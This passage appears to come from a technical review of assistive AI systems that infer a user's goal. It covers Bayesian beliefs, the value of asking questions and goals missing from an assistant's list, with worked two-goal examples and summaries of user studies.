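They then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with purely reward-driven models did worst. The best were trained with models that combined imitation with planning, as was the assistant in the study with people. No other assistant was tested with real players, so how much a poor human model hurts performance with people has not yet been measured.

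End-to-end training can in principle replace the simulated human with the real one by fine-tuning on the user's own data. Reddy and colleagues did this with their copilot, using data from the person who would use it and a reward for successful landings. This method needs a reward from each user, which most deployed assistants don't get, and a lot of practice if the first version is bad.

### What a separate belief allows

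A designer might want an explicit belief even without a performance gain, because people can inspect and change it. The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the arguments for them suggest.

BRACE's interface highlighted the inferred goal and displayed the current level of assistance. Participants rated the system highly, and Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of this to the interface's transparency. They didn't test BRACE without the display, so the display's effect is unknown.

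Joint training also makes the displayed belief harder to trust. Farhadi and colleagues explain that reward pushes the inference module to change its probabilities when they lead to poor assistance. A module trained this way may output whatever number makes the controller behave well, even if that isn't the probability of the goal. If users will read the belief, a designer has good reason to block the reward signal or check the probabilities again after training.

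**Changing the prior or the likelihood.** Suppose the designer of the two-goal assistant learns that a particular user wants A only 20% of the time. With the new prior, the belief after two steps toward A is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.64}{0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.09} = 0.64,$$

so the assistant waits. A third step raises the belief to 0.83, and it helps. The designer has changed one number and retrained nothing. A recurrent policy would need new training, unless it had already learned to take the prior as an input.

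The same correction works on a learned goal predictor if the designer knows the prior in its training data. The designer multiplies each goal's predicted probability by its new prior, divides by its old one, and rescales the results to add up to one. Changing the likelihood is harder, because a learned predictor doesn't store the human model separately. If people's steps are uninformative, a designer can replace 0.8 and 0.3 with equal numbers in Bayes' rule, but would have to retrain a learned predictor.

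Correcting the belief helps only if the policy uses it. AssistanceZero without search did not use the corrected belief, and Qiu and colleagues' original language model largely didn't either.

**Asking when uncertain.** A belief lets the assistant calculate what a question is worth. In the two-goal example, if an answer would settle the goal, the assistant would help only when the goal is A. With a belief of $p$ in A, asking is worth

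$$p - \max(0,\; 4p - 3),$$

before subtracting the cost of the question. The value is highest at $p = 0.75$, where the assistant is indifferent between helping and waiting.

The assistant's estimate of a question's value is only as accurate as its belief about the goal. After two uninformative steps toward A, the assistant values a question at 0.37. The question's true value is 1.5, because the answer would replace an expected loss of 1 with an expected gain of 0.5. If the penalty for asking is 0.4, the assistant won't ask, although it should. A wrong human model can therefore also keep the assistant from asking questions that might have revealed the error.

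None of these studies with people tested an assistant that asked about the goal. Javdani and colleagues avoided questions because they expected users to find them frustrating. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a robot that instead steers the interaction toward moments when people with different goals would act differently. For example, pancakes and muffins both start with batter, so watching someone mix it reveals little, and the robot tries to reach the step where the recipes differ. It finds such moments by adding up the differences between the predicted next actions for every pair of goals, and it weighs this information against progress on the task.

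In a game of hide-and-seek and a cooking task with up to 30 meals, the robot inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods. The approach needs a complete list of goals and an explicit human model for each one, and a wrong model could lead the robot to moments that reveal nothing about the person's goal.

### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the person in the two-goal example wants C, which is not on the assistant's list of goals but lies in the same direction as A. After the person takes two steps that way, the assistant is confident enough to help with A. It loses 3 points every time because the person wants C.

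Adding "something else" to the list of possible goals gives limited protection. Suppose this option starts with a probability of 0.25, A and B share the rest, and steps in either direction are equally likely under "something else". After two steps toward A, the belief in A is 0.71 and the assistant waits. After three it is 0.82 and the assistant makes the same mistake. "Something else" becomes the most probable option only when the person's behaviour fits none of the listed goals, and going to C looks just like going to A.

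*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of possible goals change while the person works. A language model generates likely goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene, and adds new ones as the scene changes. A particle filter tracks the person's goal, using Bayes' rule to give more weight to goals whose robot motions point in the same direction as the person's joystick.

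Three rules limit the damage from a wrong guess:

- The robot helps only when one goal has a weight above 0.8, and even then the person's command makes up 90% of the motion.
- No goal can have a weight above 0.95. With the numbers of the two-goal example, three steps away from A would bring a belief of 0.95 below one half, compared with six for a belief of 0.999.
- If the command points away from the motion for every listed goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes this into account in its next proposals.

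Like the "something else" option, the last rule fails when a person reaches for an unlisted object next to a listed one, because the person would still seem to want the listed one.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks and compared it with steering without help and with two recent assistants, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER also uses a large pretrained model to guess the goal, but it carries out the whole task once it has chosen one. SAPS blends the person's commands with a large pretrained robot policy, and users told it their goal aloud.

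On tasks for which the robot already had suitable skills, the particle filter had a higher success rate and a shorter total time than both CASPER and SAPS. Its success rate and total time were similar to those of unaided steering, but people spent less time at the controls. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the particle filter overall. Some complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Eight ranked SAPS last, and users said that it often resisted their input. SAPS didn't have to infer the goal, so knowing what a person wants is not enough to make an assistant helpful.

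On unfamiliar tasks, the particle filter reached 100% success by the third attempt, and SAPS succeeded about 67% of the time. People repeated these tasks three times only with the particle filter, so their own practice may explain part of the gain. People liked the assistant with a changing list of goals, but the study did not test a fixed list, so it doesn't show how much worse a fixed list would have been for them. Fu and colleagues would need that comparison to separate the benefit of new goals from the benefits of gentler assistance and skills that improve with use.

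Some assistants, such as Reddy and colleagues' raw-command copilot, don't use a list of possible goals. *AvE* (2020) also avoids one by training an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much control their actions give them over what happens next. In Lunar Lander, this means keeping the craft stable enough to steer, which raised the success rate of simulated pilots. An empowerment assistant has no list that could omit the true goal, but it can't finish a task on the person's behalf. AssistanceZero does predict the goal, but it predicts each cell of the house separately, so it doesn't rule out any house entirely. It may still give a very low probability to a house unlike any in its training data.
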